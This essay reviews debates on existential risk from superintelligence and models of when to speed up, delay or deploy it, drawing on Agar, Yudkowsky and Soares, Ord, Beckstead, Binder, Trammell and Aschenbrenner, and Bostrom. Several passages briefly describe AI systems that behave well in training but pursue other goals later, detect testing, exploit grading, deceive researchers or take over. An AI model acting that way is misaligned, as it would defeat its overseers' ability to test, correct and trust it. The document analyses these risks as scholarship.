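In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) accepts that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence but denies that this is a reason to wait. He argues that people can reasonably expect to solve some unsolved problems. In 2015 the best electric car could travel 435 kilometres on a charge. Engineers could not yet build a battery that lasted 600, but they knew roughly where the solution would come from. By contrast, nobody has a comparable idea of how to fetch a live tyrannosaur with a time machine. Agar thinks that controlling AI is like improving batteries, and that delaying AI would delay the solution because it will come from progress in AI.

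The reason for this optimism is that machines gain the ability to act only gradually. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a trip there. Agar expected early AI agents to be clumsy enough for people to notice their mistakes. For example, a cancer research system that formed the goal of giving people cancer might start recommending tobacco and sunbeds. Programmers could then rewrite the code and try again. As agents improved, they would also keep one another in check.

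Developers have had many chances to correct weak agents, although the corrected systems still show bad behaviour in tests. The comparison with batteries is less convincing. Developers train modern AI as a network with billions of numerical settings, so they cannot simply find a bad goal and delete it as they might a line of code. Corrections that work on a clumsy agent may also fail on one that can tell when people are testing it, a problem that engineers don't face with batteries.

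If solving the problem requires AI progress, that supports steady progress more than fast progress, because researchers need time to study each generation of systems before the next one arrives. A pause before there were any capable systems to study might have achieved little, but the same pause later could be very useful.

Agar concedes that AI research raises the risk of extinction by AI from zero to a low level. He compares this to a morning jog, which briefly raises the chance of a heart attack but is still worthwhile for most healthy people. The comparison is reasonable if the risk is as low as he thinks, but the two sides disagree about how large it is. Extinction would also kill everyone, whereas a jogger risks only their own life.

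### Yudkowsky and Soares

Agar observed that Bostrom's pessimism about control, taken literally, implies that we should abandon AI altogether. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, comes much closer to that position. As Aaronson explains in a blog post, "it" means sufficiently powerful AI. The book's warning applies to any developer, careful or reckless, who uses anything like present methods and understanding.

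Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that developers grow modern AI systems more than they design them. Developers adjust a network until its outputs score well, without knowing what goals the process has produced. Lawfare quotes the warning that nobody can get the AI they want "just by training it to be nice and hoping". Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with almost no calories. An AI might likewise be helpful in training but pursue something quite different once it has more options.

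They are just as confident about who would win a conflict, which they compare to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. They also explain why trial and error might fail. Developers have to test their methods on systems too weak to take over, then rely on those methods with systems strong enough to. Engineers face a similar problem with space probes, which they can test on the ground but often cannot repair after launch.

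The comparison with evolution is a good reason to be unsure what training will produce, but a weaker reason to be nearly certain that everyone would die. Unlike evolution, developers can to some extent inspect what they are making and change their methods after a mistake. Evolution also favoured people who loved their children, and people still do. Training might similarly produce goals that are imperfect but leave people room to live. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even goals close to the intended ones would be fatal, because the most efficient way to satisfy a strange goal would probably leave no place for humans.

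They want governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. This is still a form of delay, since they accept that people with a much better understanding might one day build it safely. They suggest making people more intelligent in the meantime, though in 2008 Yudkowsky doubted that people could become more intelligent soon enough to matter.

### How large is the risk?

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives the best-known comparison of existential risks. Its figures, including the 10% for AI, are Ord's own judgement after reading the research and talking to experts. He started from a roughly even chance that AI would outperform people at almost every task within the century, so his 10% implies about a 20% risk of catastrophe if such AI arrives. In a 2024 talk, he said that language models may reduce the risk because they learn from human writing and may absorb some human values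 from it, but that companies had added to the risk by starting to race one another.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more systematic method in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range questions. Participants made forecasts, argued for months and could win prizes for persuading others, but the two groups still disagreed widely at the end. In a 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues.

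| Group and date | Outcome | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within a century | 10% | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 (median) | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 1% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction or similarly severe loss of power | 5% | Not asked | Not asked |

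Ord and both tournament groups rank AI as the greatest risk, but their estimates of that risk differ by a factor of up to 26. The ranking also depends on the outcome being forecast. The median superforecaster gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity and AI about 2%, but thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to kill everyone.

Some recent warnings are more urgent. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets'*, a Forbes Australia report from that month. He worries that training rewards AI for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that AI is learning to exploit the grading. His statement doesn't include a percentage, and a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone.

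These estimates are weak evidence. Astronomers can estimate how often asteroids hit by counting craters, but there is no similar record for superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought the lack of statistics made AI more worrying, because no precise model can put an upper limit on the danger, though no such model sets a lower limit either. Armstrong has proposed judging predictions about AI by the kind of argument behind them, and most of these figures rest on expert judgement. Experts usually improve through feedback, but they can't get any on extinction because nobody would survive to learn that a low forecast was wrong.

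Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. The median in the 2023 survey rose from 5% to 10% when the question specifically mentioned people's failure to control AI. Forecasters have also underestimated the speed of progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust low estimates of risk that assume slow progress, although fast progress need not end in catastrophe.

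Disagreements about each step of an argument also compound. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if people build superintelligence, training gives it harmful goals, attempts to correct it fail, and the AI wins the conflict that follows. Someone who thinks each step is 90% likely, given the earlier ones, gets a total risk of about 66%. At 50% per step, the total is about 6%, and at 20% it is less than 0.2%.

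In a reply to the economist Bryan Caplan published by Econlib (2016), Yudkowsky agreed that technology has a good record so far, but argued that a specific forecast of disaster can outweigh that general trend when estimating the risk from AI. If telescopes showed a giant asteroid heading for the Earth, nobody would expect it to miss because living standards had always risen. But astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested laws, and nobody can yet predict an AI's goals that way.

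## Would earlier AI lower or raise the total risk of extinction?

Nick Beckstead, Damon Binder, and the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner have built models that weigh the danger of hurrying against the danger of waiting. These models are based on the impersonal view and consider only whether humanity survives, so the only harm from delay is extra exposure to risk. Models based on the lifespans of people now alive measure the harm of delay differently.

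### Beckstead's threshold

Beckstead's figures come from *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an informal survey at a conference in Oxford in July 2008. Participants gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median guess for human extinction from any cause was 19%.

| Cause | Median chance of extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Weapons based on molecular nanotechnology | 5% |
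| Superintelligent AI | 5% |
| All wars | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.03% |

These numbers are weak evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and warned that several cognitive biases had probably affected the rest. People who attend a conference on catastrophes are also likely to worry about them more than most people do.

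Beckstead (2015), in *Differential Technological Development*, used the survey to help the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, think about which areas of science might be dangerous to speed up. He subtracted the 5 points of AI risk from the total of 19 and spread the remaining 14 evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, which gives about 0.16 points a year. He then assumed that AI, if developed safely, would make the other risks negligible as soon as it arrived. Under that assumption, each year of speed-up avoids about 0.16 points of risk.

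The speed-up also leaves less time to prepare, so it may raise the risk from AI. It still lowers the total risk unless it raises AI risk by more than 0.16 percentage points, a relative increase of 3.29% over the original 5%. For a ten-year speed-up, the limit is ten times as high, at 32.94%, so AI risk could rise from 5% to about 6.6% before the total risk increased.

The limit depends heavily on how AI risk compares with all the other risks combined. A year of speed-up removes one eighty-fifth of the other risks, or 1.18%. If AI risk equals those risks combined, the speed-up can raise AI risk by up to 1.18% without raising total risk. If AI is ten times as dangerous as everything else combined, the limit is a tenth of that, or about 0.12%.

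| AI risk compared with all other risks | Largest acceptable rise in AI risk, 1 year sooner | 10 years sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 11.76% | 117.65% |
| 0.3 to 1 | 3.92% | 39.22% |
| 1 to 1 | 1.18% | 11.76% |
| 3 to 1 | 0.39% | 3.92% |
| 10 to 1 | 0.12% | 1.18% |

In a comment on the GiveWell blog post, Brian Tomasik put the ratio close to 10 and concluded that Beckstead's model implies we should not speed up AI. Ord's later estimates imply a ratio a little above 1, which gives a limit of just under 1% a year.

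### How much does a year of preparation help?

Beckstead could not think of a simple and reasonable way to model how much the risk from AI would rise if progress were faster, so he gave an example in which 20 more years of research would halve that risk, from 5% to 2.5%. The research would then remove an average of 0.125 percentage points of risk a year, while each year of waiting would add 0.16 points from other dangers. Under these assumptions, speeding up would lower the total risk on average.

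If the starting risk is instead 20% and everything else stays the same, halving it over 20 years removes 10 points, or 0.5 points a year. That is three times the risk that a year of waiting adds, so delay is safer. Delay becomes the safer choice once the starting risk exceeds about 6.6%, which is not far above the survey's 5%. Many people who work on AI risk would put the starting risk well above 6.6%.

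Even at 5% the result is close. Beckstead's average spreads the benefit of research evenly over the 20 years. If research instead removes the same fraction of the remaining risk each year, the first year cuts the risk by about 0.17 percentage points and the twentieth by only 0.09. A short delay would then be barely worthwhile, and a full 20-year delay would not be.

The result also depends on the risk from nanotechnology. Nanotechnology weapons and accidents account for 5.5 points in the survey, more than a third of all the risk from sources other than AI. Someone who no longer expects them this century is left with about 8.5 points of non-AI risk, or 0.1 a year. That is less than the 0.125 points that a year of research removes in Beckstead's example, so the conclusion reverses even if their opinion about AI stays the same. This calculation is rough, because medians for separate risks need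 not add up to the median for the total.

Beckstead listed many other weaknesses. The most important is that the risks from future technologies are not spread evenly over the century. They seem small now and will probably peak later. If AI would arrive in 2050 and atomically precise manufacturing in 2060, getting AI a year sooner would not reduce the risks from the manufacturing, because AI would come first anyway. If AI would otherwise arrive just after the other technology, a small speed-up could reverse their order, and the two-technology calculation gives the largest benefit in that case.

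Beckstead also thought that AI might make biological weapons much less dangerous but still leave nuclear weapons able to cause great destruction. The survey's 5% for AI depends on when participants expected AI to arrive and how well prepared they expected people to be by then, but nobody asked them to state these assumptions. Someone who gave 5% because they expected AI in 2080 might have given a much higher figure for 2030.

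The model leaves out several effects of speed. The pace of research could change which country or company gets advanced AI first, and the political climate when that happens. In 2015, Beckstead thought that the world was relatively peaceful and that this made developers more likely to put safety first. Tomasik argued that people who care much more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness should oppose speeding up AI even if doing so lowers the risk of extinction, because advanced AI might spread suffering through space.

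Beckstead concluded that the net effect of faster AI progress on total risk was unclear, which seems right. His model is most useful for showing people what their own estimates imply. It also shows that two people can agree about nearly everything and still disagree about whether to speed up AI.

### When is superintelligence safe enough to deploy?

Beckstead compared one arrival date with a slightly earlier one. Damon Binder's 2021 model gives the level of risk at which people should stop waiting and deploy a superintelligent system.

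Let S(t) be the chance that humanity survives until year t without superintelligence, and let r(t) be the risk of catastrophe if people deploy it in that year. Humanity has to survive both the wait and the deployment, so its chance of success is S(t) × (1 − r(t)). The first factor shrinks as time passes, and the second grows as the system becomes safer. The best time to deploy is when their product is largest.

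Now let b be the yearly hazard from other dangers, and suppose that safety work removes a fraction k of the remaining deployment risk each year. Waiting a little longer has two effects:

- It lowers the risk of deployment at a rate of k × r a year.
- It exposes humanity to the other dangers at a rate of b a year. This matters only if the deployment would have gone well, because otherwise humanity was lost in any case. The cost is therefore b × (1 − r).

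People should wait as long as r, the risk of extinction from deploying AI, is above b / (b + k), and deploy when it reaches that threshold. Here b is the yearly background hazard and k is the yearly rate at which the deployment risk falls. If b is 0.1% and k is 10%, the threshold is 0.001 / 0.101, or about 1%.

| Background hazard per year | Deployment risk falls 10% a year | Falls 2% a year | Falls 1% a year |
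|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 33% | 50% |

Suppose that deployment today would carry a 10% risk. With the figures that give the 1% threshold, the best wait is about 23 years. Other dangers would have a 2.3% chance of destroying humanity in that time, bringing the total risk to about 3.3%, a third of the risk of deploying at once. If safety work removes only 2% of the risk each year, the best wait is about 37 years, but the total risk falls only to about 8.2%. Slower progress on safety means accepting a higher risk at deployment, and it makes waiting much less valuable.

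By the same formula, Beckstead's example was a close call. His figures amount to a background hazard of about 0.16% a year and a deployment risk that halves every 20 years, which give a threshold of about 4.5%. If deployment risk starts at 5%, people should wait about three years, but if it starts at 20%, they should wait more than 40.

The model also limits how long waiting can be worthwhile. If the background hazard never falls below some fixed level, humanity will eventually go extinct if it waits forever, so even a very dangerous system is better than none. With a 10% deployment risk and a hazard of 0.1% a year, waiting more than about 105 years can never be worthwhile, because by then the other dangers alone would have posed as much risk as deploying at the start. This result assumes that nothing except superintelligence will ever make the world safe.

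Nobody knows the value of k, and it is unlikely to be constant. Researchers might make little progress for years and then find a method that removes most of the risk, or discover that a system they had trusted was deceiving them, which would sharply raise the estimated risk. The comparison between k × r and b × (1 − r) still holds at each moment when k changes, but it can mislead someone who looks only at the present. If safety research is stuck this year but will speed up later, perhaps because researchers will have better AI systems to study, the comparison may favour deploying now even though a longer wait would be better.

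### Actors who fear for their own survival

Binder pointed out that most governments and companies care more about their own survival than about humanity's, so the background hazard b that matters to them is higher. A government that sees a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war would accept a deployment risk of 9.1% if that risk were falling by 10% a year. Humanity, with a background hazard of 0.1%, should accept only about 1%.

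Sharing safety methods can then backfire. If deployment carries a 15% risk, for example, both the government and everyone else might prefer to wait. If somebody then publishes a technique that cuts the risk to 8%, the frightened government goes ahead, even though the risk is still far too high for humanity. Economists know of a similar effect in road safety, where drivers with better brakes may drive faster.

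This argument also has to account for what the government would have done without the technique. If the risk was falling by 10% a year anyway, the government would have waited about five years and then deployed at 9.1%. Deploying now at 8% is slightly better for everyone than that. Publishing the technique raises total risk only if something else would have changed in those five years, for example if countries would have had time to agree on a common standard or the threat that frightened the government would have gone away. The case for keeping safety methods secret is therefore weaker than the case for reducing the fear that makes governments hurry.

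### Could faster growth end a time of perils?

Beckstead and Binder treat the other dangers as fixed, but technological progress changes them too. The astronomer Carl Sagan used the phrase "time of perils" for the period when a civilisation has learned how to destroy itself but has not yet learned restraint. The time-of-perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. If that is true, faster growth might be safer because it gets people through the dangerous period sooner.

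*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019) gives an economic reason to expect such a period to end. In its model, total consumption raises the hazard rate and total spending on safety lowers it. A poor society spends nearly everything on consumption, so its risk grows with its economy. As people get richer, another dollar of consumption adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying. So they shift workers and scientists into safety, and the risk begins to fall. Works in Progress' *Securing posterity* argues in everyday terms that people now sacrifice much more to prevent deaths than they did a hundred years ago because they are richer.

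Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have found a similar pattern in pollution. The curve does not always appear in Aschenbrenner's model. The outcome depends on how the risk changes when consumption and safety spending grow in the same proportion. If the risk falls, growth makes the world safer even when the share spent on safety never changes. If it rises moderately, people can still bring it down by spending a larger share on safety. But if it rises steeply and new discoveries quickly become harder to make, an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable.

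Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the argument and separated three cases, which lead to different conclusions about speed.

### State risk alone

In the simplest case, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. For example, a world that can make engineered viruses has a different hazard rate once it can also make vaccines against them. Humanity passes through these levels in a fixed order, and the speed of progress determines only how long it stays at each one.

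Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage of technological development, with a 0.5% risk of extinction each year. If the stage lasts 40 years, humanity has about an 82% chance of surviving it. If development goes twice as fast, the stage lasts 20 years and the chance rises to about 90%. People living through the faster development might see the yearly risk climb more steeply and conclude that progress was making them less safe, but their chance of surviving the whole stage would be higher.

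The benefit of speeding up disappears if the hazard never falls towards zero, because catastrophe is then certain eventually and a temporary acceleration cannot prevent it. Stopping does not help either, because a world that stays at any level of technology with a positive hazard will also be destroyed eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than it is today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

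This result applies only when every relevant technology speeds up together. It does not support speeding up a dangerous technology without also speeding up the defences against it.

### State risk with policy

Laws and safety spending also affect the hazard, and they may not keep pace with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety policy improves on a fixed schedule, however fast technology grows. The hazard at time t is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard over all time is finite and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving forever. If technology grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, policy improves too slowly to offset it, so the total hazard is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

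They get the opposite result when a planner continually chooses the best balance between consumption and safety, even if the planner cares little about the distant future. At first, the planner does best to accept the risks of new technology in full, so the hazard rises. Later, the planner gives up more and more possible consumption for safety, and the hazard falls. Faster growth helps by shortening the dangerous period. It also makes the future richer, which gives people more to protect, so they choose stricter policies today.

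Whether the hazard falls fast enough for humanity to survive in the long run depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Survival is possible only if each doubling of a person's income adds less to their well-being than the one before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the economic evidence supports this condition.

In one simulation, the hazard is 0.1% a year at present and starts to fall about 25 years from now, which gives humanity about a 65% chance of long-run survival. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. Some of the parameters were chosen to make the graph clear, so the 65% is not a forecast, but the small effect of the leap is informative. If the leap itself carried an extra one-off risk of more than about 1.1%, it would do more harm than good. Few people who worry about superintelligence would put the risk of a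 ten-year jump in AI that low.

### Transition risk

In the third case, the danger comes from developing new technology, not from having it. If ten experiments each had a 1% chance of destroying the world, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving all ten, whether it ran them over ten years or five. Running them sooner would not change the total risk, but stopping after the fifth would reduce it. The economist Chad Jones assumes this kind of risk in his models of risky technology.

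Speed matters if it changes the danger of each experiment. Suppose that running two experiments a year leaves people less time to learn from each one, so the risk of each rises from 1% to 1.5%. The chance of surviving all ten falls to about 86%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe this with an exponent, ζ (zeta), which measures how steeply the yearly hazard rises with the speed of progress. If the hazard rises in proportion to speed, ζ is 1 and speed has no effect on total risk. Faster progress raises total risk if ζ is above 1 and lowers it if ζ is below 1. In the example, ζ is about 1.6, because doubling the speed triples the yearly hazard.

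Good policy relaxes the condition. When many risky experiments happen at once, safety measures that cover all of them become more valuable, so a sensible planner provides more protection. Once society has begun to make sacrifices for safety, acceleration can reduce total risk in the model even when ζ is well above 1. But this works only for shared protection. Monitoring a city's sewage for new viruses covers all its laboratories and costs the same however many there are, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their model exaggerates the role of shared protection, and that acceleration would probably not reduce risk in some other plausible models.

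Their newest version states the general result more cautiously, describing the risk-minimising growth rate as "typically positive" and adding that it may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from it on the conflict between the two kinds of risk. If faster experimentation raises the hazard more than proportionally, there can be a limit to how fast it is safe to go. Even then, the safest growth rate is above zero as long as the world faces any state risk.

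### Which case does AI resemble?

AI mostly resembles the third case. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's slides for a 2025 conference give "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of transition risk. The danger that a new system takes control arises mainly when people build and deploy it. But some risks from AI accumulate over time, such as the chance that somebody uses a widely available model to make a virus. Faster progress could shorten the time we are exposed to such risks if it brought defences sooner.

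The slides set out three conditions under which someone who cares only about survival should want faster AI, though each is doubtful for AI. First, AI must speed up all technology. Second, the hazard must depend mainly on the level of technology, or must not rise much more than proportionally with the speed of progress. Third, governments must balance consumption against safety well.

AI may well speed up software and weapons design long before it speeds up vaccine factories or treaties, so progress would be unbalanced. Doubling the speed of progress would probably also more than double the hazard, because researchers would have less time to learn from each generation of AI. Some safety work can be shared, since one method for detecting deception might work on many models, but finding such a method still takes time.

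The condition about governments is the hardest to defend. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Thornley, who argue that actual policy on existential risk is far from the best available, even by the standards of people who care little about the distant future. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the 2019 draft, adds that countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. The wealth effect is also slow. At 2% growth, people become only about 10% richer in five years, so if advanced AI arrives that soon, the extra wealth will not have changed their attitude to risk much.

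*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers what would happen if AI ran the economy and made the choices that a human planner makes in the model. Such a system would probably take the risk of extinction into account, but it might underestimate that risk if its values became fixed before anyone realised that growth was causing it.

A commentator in Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* takes a simpler message from the research, arguing that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, then taking them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to AI risk. That is correct if the danger comes from the time spent at each step. If it comes from taking the steps themselves, going faster doesn't reduce the risk, and it increases the risk when people need the time between steps to work out how to take the next one safely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that their result has no bearing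 on how strictly governments should regulate the use of AI, or on whether to slow particular parts of its development.

### Will the time of perils end?

Any argument for hurrying through a dangerous period depends on a safer one following. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall. People who think existential risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be even more powerful. Without some reason to think otherwise, one might expect the risk to keep rising.

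Thorstad examines three reasons the risk might fall. One is that humanity might become wiser, as Sagan and Ord hoped, but Thorstad finds little detail about how this would happen or how much it would help. For example, the government of a fully united world would care about everyone's safety, not just one nation's. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so unity would multiply the number of people their governments care about by at most twenty. Thorstad thinks the risk would have to fall by a much larger factor.

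Settling other planets would mainly protect against natural disasters, which are a tiny part of the risk in Ord's estimates. In the near future, it would do little against a hostile superintelligence, which could presumably reach Mars too.

Thorstad regards Aschenbrenner's Kuznets curve as one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but raises several objections. The 2019 model treated consumption as the source of danger, whereas the risks that worry people most come from technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, because a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also steer one towards it. And safety is a global public good, which each country would prefer others to pay for. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model withstands Thorstad's criticism of the earlier draft. The newer model does treat technology itself as a source of risk, but it does not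 solve the problem of countries leaving the cost of safety to others, because it assumes a single planner who chooses well.

How long the dangerous period lasts matters as much as whether it ends. Thorstad considers a world where the risk of extinction is 20% per century and later falls to 0.1%. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth about as much as 16 extra centuries of human life. If it lasts twenty centuries, the same reduction is worth less than half a century, because humanity will probably not survive to reach the safe period. People who expect a long dangerous period therefore have less reason to make large sacrifices now to reduce existential risk, whether by speeding AI up or slowing it down.

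Thorstad deliberately sets aside the argument that AI itself might end the time of perils by putting a single capable system in charge of managing risks. In an earlier post, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he concluded that the arguments that do not appeal to AI are too weak. If he is right, superintelligence may be the only way out of a permanently dangerous world, and by Binder's limit on patience, people should build it eventually, even at considerable risk. If Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right instead that richer societies will reduce the other risks by themselves, the background hazard will fall with time and there is less reason to hurry.

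Both Beckstead and Binder assume that safe AI ends the danger. If superintelligence instead only halves the background hazard, from 0.1% to 0.05% a year, the acceptable risk under Binder's formula falls from about 1% to about 0.5%. If the world remains as dangerous as before, perhaps because several superintelligences threaten one another, no deployment risk is worth taking for the sake of survival.

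## Does the answer change if people now alive come first?

The models of Beckstead, Binder, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give no weight to deaths during a delay. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing, a ten-year delay would deprive some 600 million people of the chance of a much longer life.

How heavily those deaths count depends on whether people who don't exist yet count too. The impersonal view behind those models includes them, and there could be so many that even 600 million deaths barely affect the comparison. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist. Its appeal, as Thornley explains, is that not creating a person who would have had a good life leaves no existing person worse off. Many people who hold such views still think it wrong to create someone who would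 suffer terribly, so they have to explain why future misery counts when future happiness does not.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work. This is surprising because he argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

Critics of AI sometimes compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because a person who refuses to play is safe, whereas everyone now alive will die anyway unless medicine improves enormously. He therefore prefers the comparison with a heart patient.

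Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at about 0.07% a year, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average, dying mainly from accidents and other causes unrelated to age.

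Suppose that launching advanced AI would kill everyone immediately with probability x, and that people now alive would live another 1,400 years on average if they survived the launch, compared with 40 years without it. Launching would then raise their life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

This limit depends on the assumption that superintelligence would stop ageing. In a November 2026 interview, Bostrom called a life expectancy of 1,200 to 1,400 years "a quite conservative lower bound". IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* points out that neither the interview nor the paper gives clinical evidence for such lifespans. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 people would otherwise have left, the limit would fall from 97% to 33%.

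Considering only two options, now or never, also makes the limit misleadingly high. A patient who would accept a very dangerous operation if it were the only option might still wait a year for a better surgeon.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's second model therefore lets people choose a launch date while safety research reduces the risk. The date that gives people now alive the longest average life is:

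t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

- t* is the number of years to wait.
- p0 is the chance that launching today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety research reduces that chance. If research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, r = −ln(1 − g), so 10% a year makes r about 0.105.
- m0 is the average person's yearly chance of dying before the launch, which is 1/40, or 2.5%.
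- m1 is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.

If the formula gives zero or less, people should launch at once. Otherwise they should wait until the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r). At that point, another year of research would save about as much expected life as would be lost to another year of ordinary deaths.

Suppose research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The threshold is then 0.0243 / 0.130, or about 19%. An initial risk of 20% would fall to that level in about 8 months, and an initial risk of 50% in about 9 years.

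Waiting makes little difference in the 20% case. Launching immediately gives an average of 1,120 more years of life, and the 8-month wait adds less than one year. In the 50% case, the 9-year wait raises the average from 700 years to about 910. But a 30-year wait would reduce the average to about 670. The risk at launch would be only 2%, but more than half of the people now alive would have died by then.

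By contrast, Binder's model gave a threshold of about 1% for the same rate of safety progress. If the risk starts at 20% or 50%, that means waiting 30 or 39 years. The two models use almost the same rule. The main difference is the yearly danger during the wait, which is a 2.5% chance of an individual dying in Bostrom's model and a 0.1% chance of human extinction in Binder's. Putting 2.5% into Binder's formula gives a threshold of 20%, very close to Bostrom's.

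Faster safety research can mean a longer wait. With an initial risk of 50%, the best wait is about 9 years if research removes 10% of the risk each year. It is under 2 years if research removes 90%, because the work is soon done. It is zero if research removes only 1%, because too many people would die before the launch became much safer. This last result shows that the model should be used with care, since on an impersonal view such slow progress would be a reason to wait much longer.

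Some readers objected that 1,400 years was an arbitrary figure. A higher figure would hardly change the timing, because even an unlimited lifespan raises the threshold only from 18.6% to 19.2%. But if people gained only 20 years, the threshold would fall to about 6%, and the best wait in the 50% case would rise from 9 years to nearly 20.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

In these results, a year of life in the distant future counts as much as one next year. Many people care less about distant benefits, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a benefit 100 years away counts for about a twentieth of the same benefit today. Most years of a 1,400-year life then add little value, so people have less to gain from an early launch.

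Superintelligence might also make life better as well as longer, which is a reason to hurry. But Bostrom finds that, with 3% discounting and 10% safety progress, even an infinitely good life after launch would justify launching immediately only if the risk were below about 34%. Above that level, the improvement in people's chances of reaching the better life outweighs the loss from waiting.

Bostrom also adjusts for caution, since few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. Using estimates from health economics, he makes each extra year worth less than the one before. His middle estimate makes a life 35 times as long worth only about 14 times as much. Applied roughly to the simplest model, this lowers the limit from 97% to 93%. The table shows the waits when research removes 10% of the risk each year. The first row comes from the timing formula,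 and the others are Bostrom's reported results.

| Assumptions | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good, caution | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
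| 3% discounting, life ten times as good | None | 4.1 years | 8.6 years |

Discounting has the opposite effect if life after launch would be much better. With an initial risk of 50% and life twice as good after launch, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

These adjustments change the waits in the table by at most a few years, but they can matter much more when safety improves slowly. If research removes only 1% of the risk each year and the initial risk is 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 3 years to 56, assuming life is no better after launch than before.

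Progress in medicine without superintelligence could also justify a longer wait. In one scenario Bostrom considers, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for a safe launch might then lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years would now. Some readers complained that he models safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. This is a serious gap, because treatments for ageing would provide much of the benefit on which the person-affecting case for superintelligence rests. Bostrom thinks such treatments are more likely if superintelligence is still decades away.

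### Who gains from an early launch?

People have 40 years left on average, but this varies widely. In the undiscounted model, someone with 10 years left would accept a launch risk of about 48%, because their yearly risk of death is much higher, while someone with 60 years left would accept about 13%. If the initial risk were 50%, the first person would want to wait about four months and the second nearly 13 years. These figures are rough because they assume that each person's risk of death stays constant with age.

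Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because old or sick people cannot wait long and people with hard lives have less to lose and more to gain. People in poor countries are younger on average than people in rich countries, but they still have somewhat fewer years left on average.

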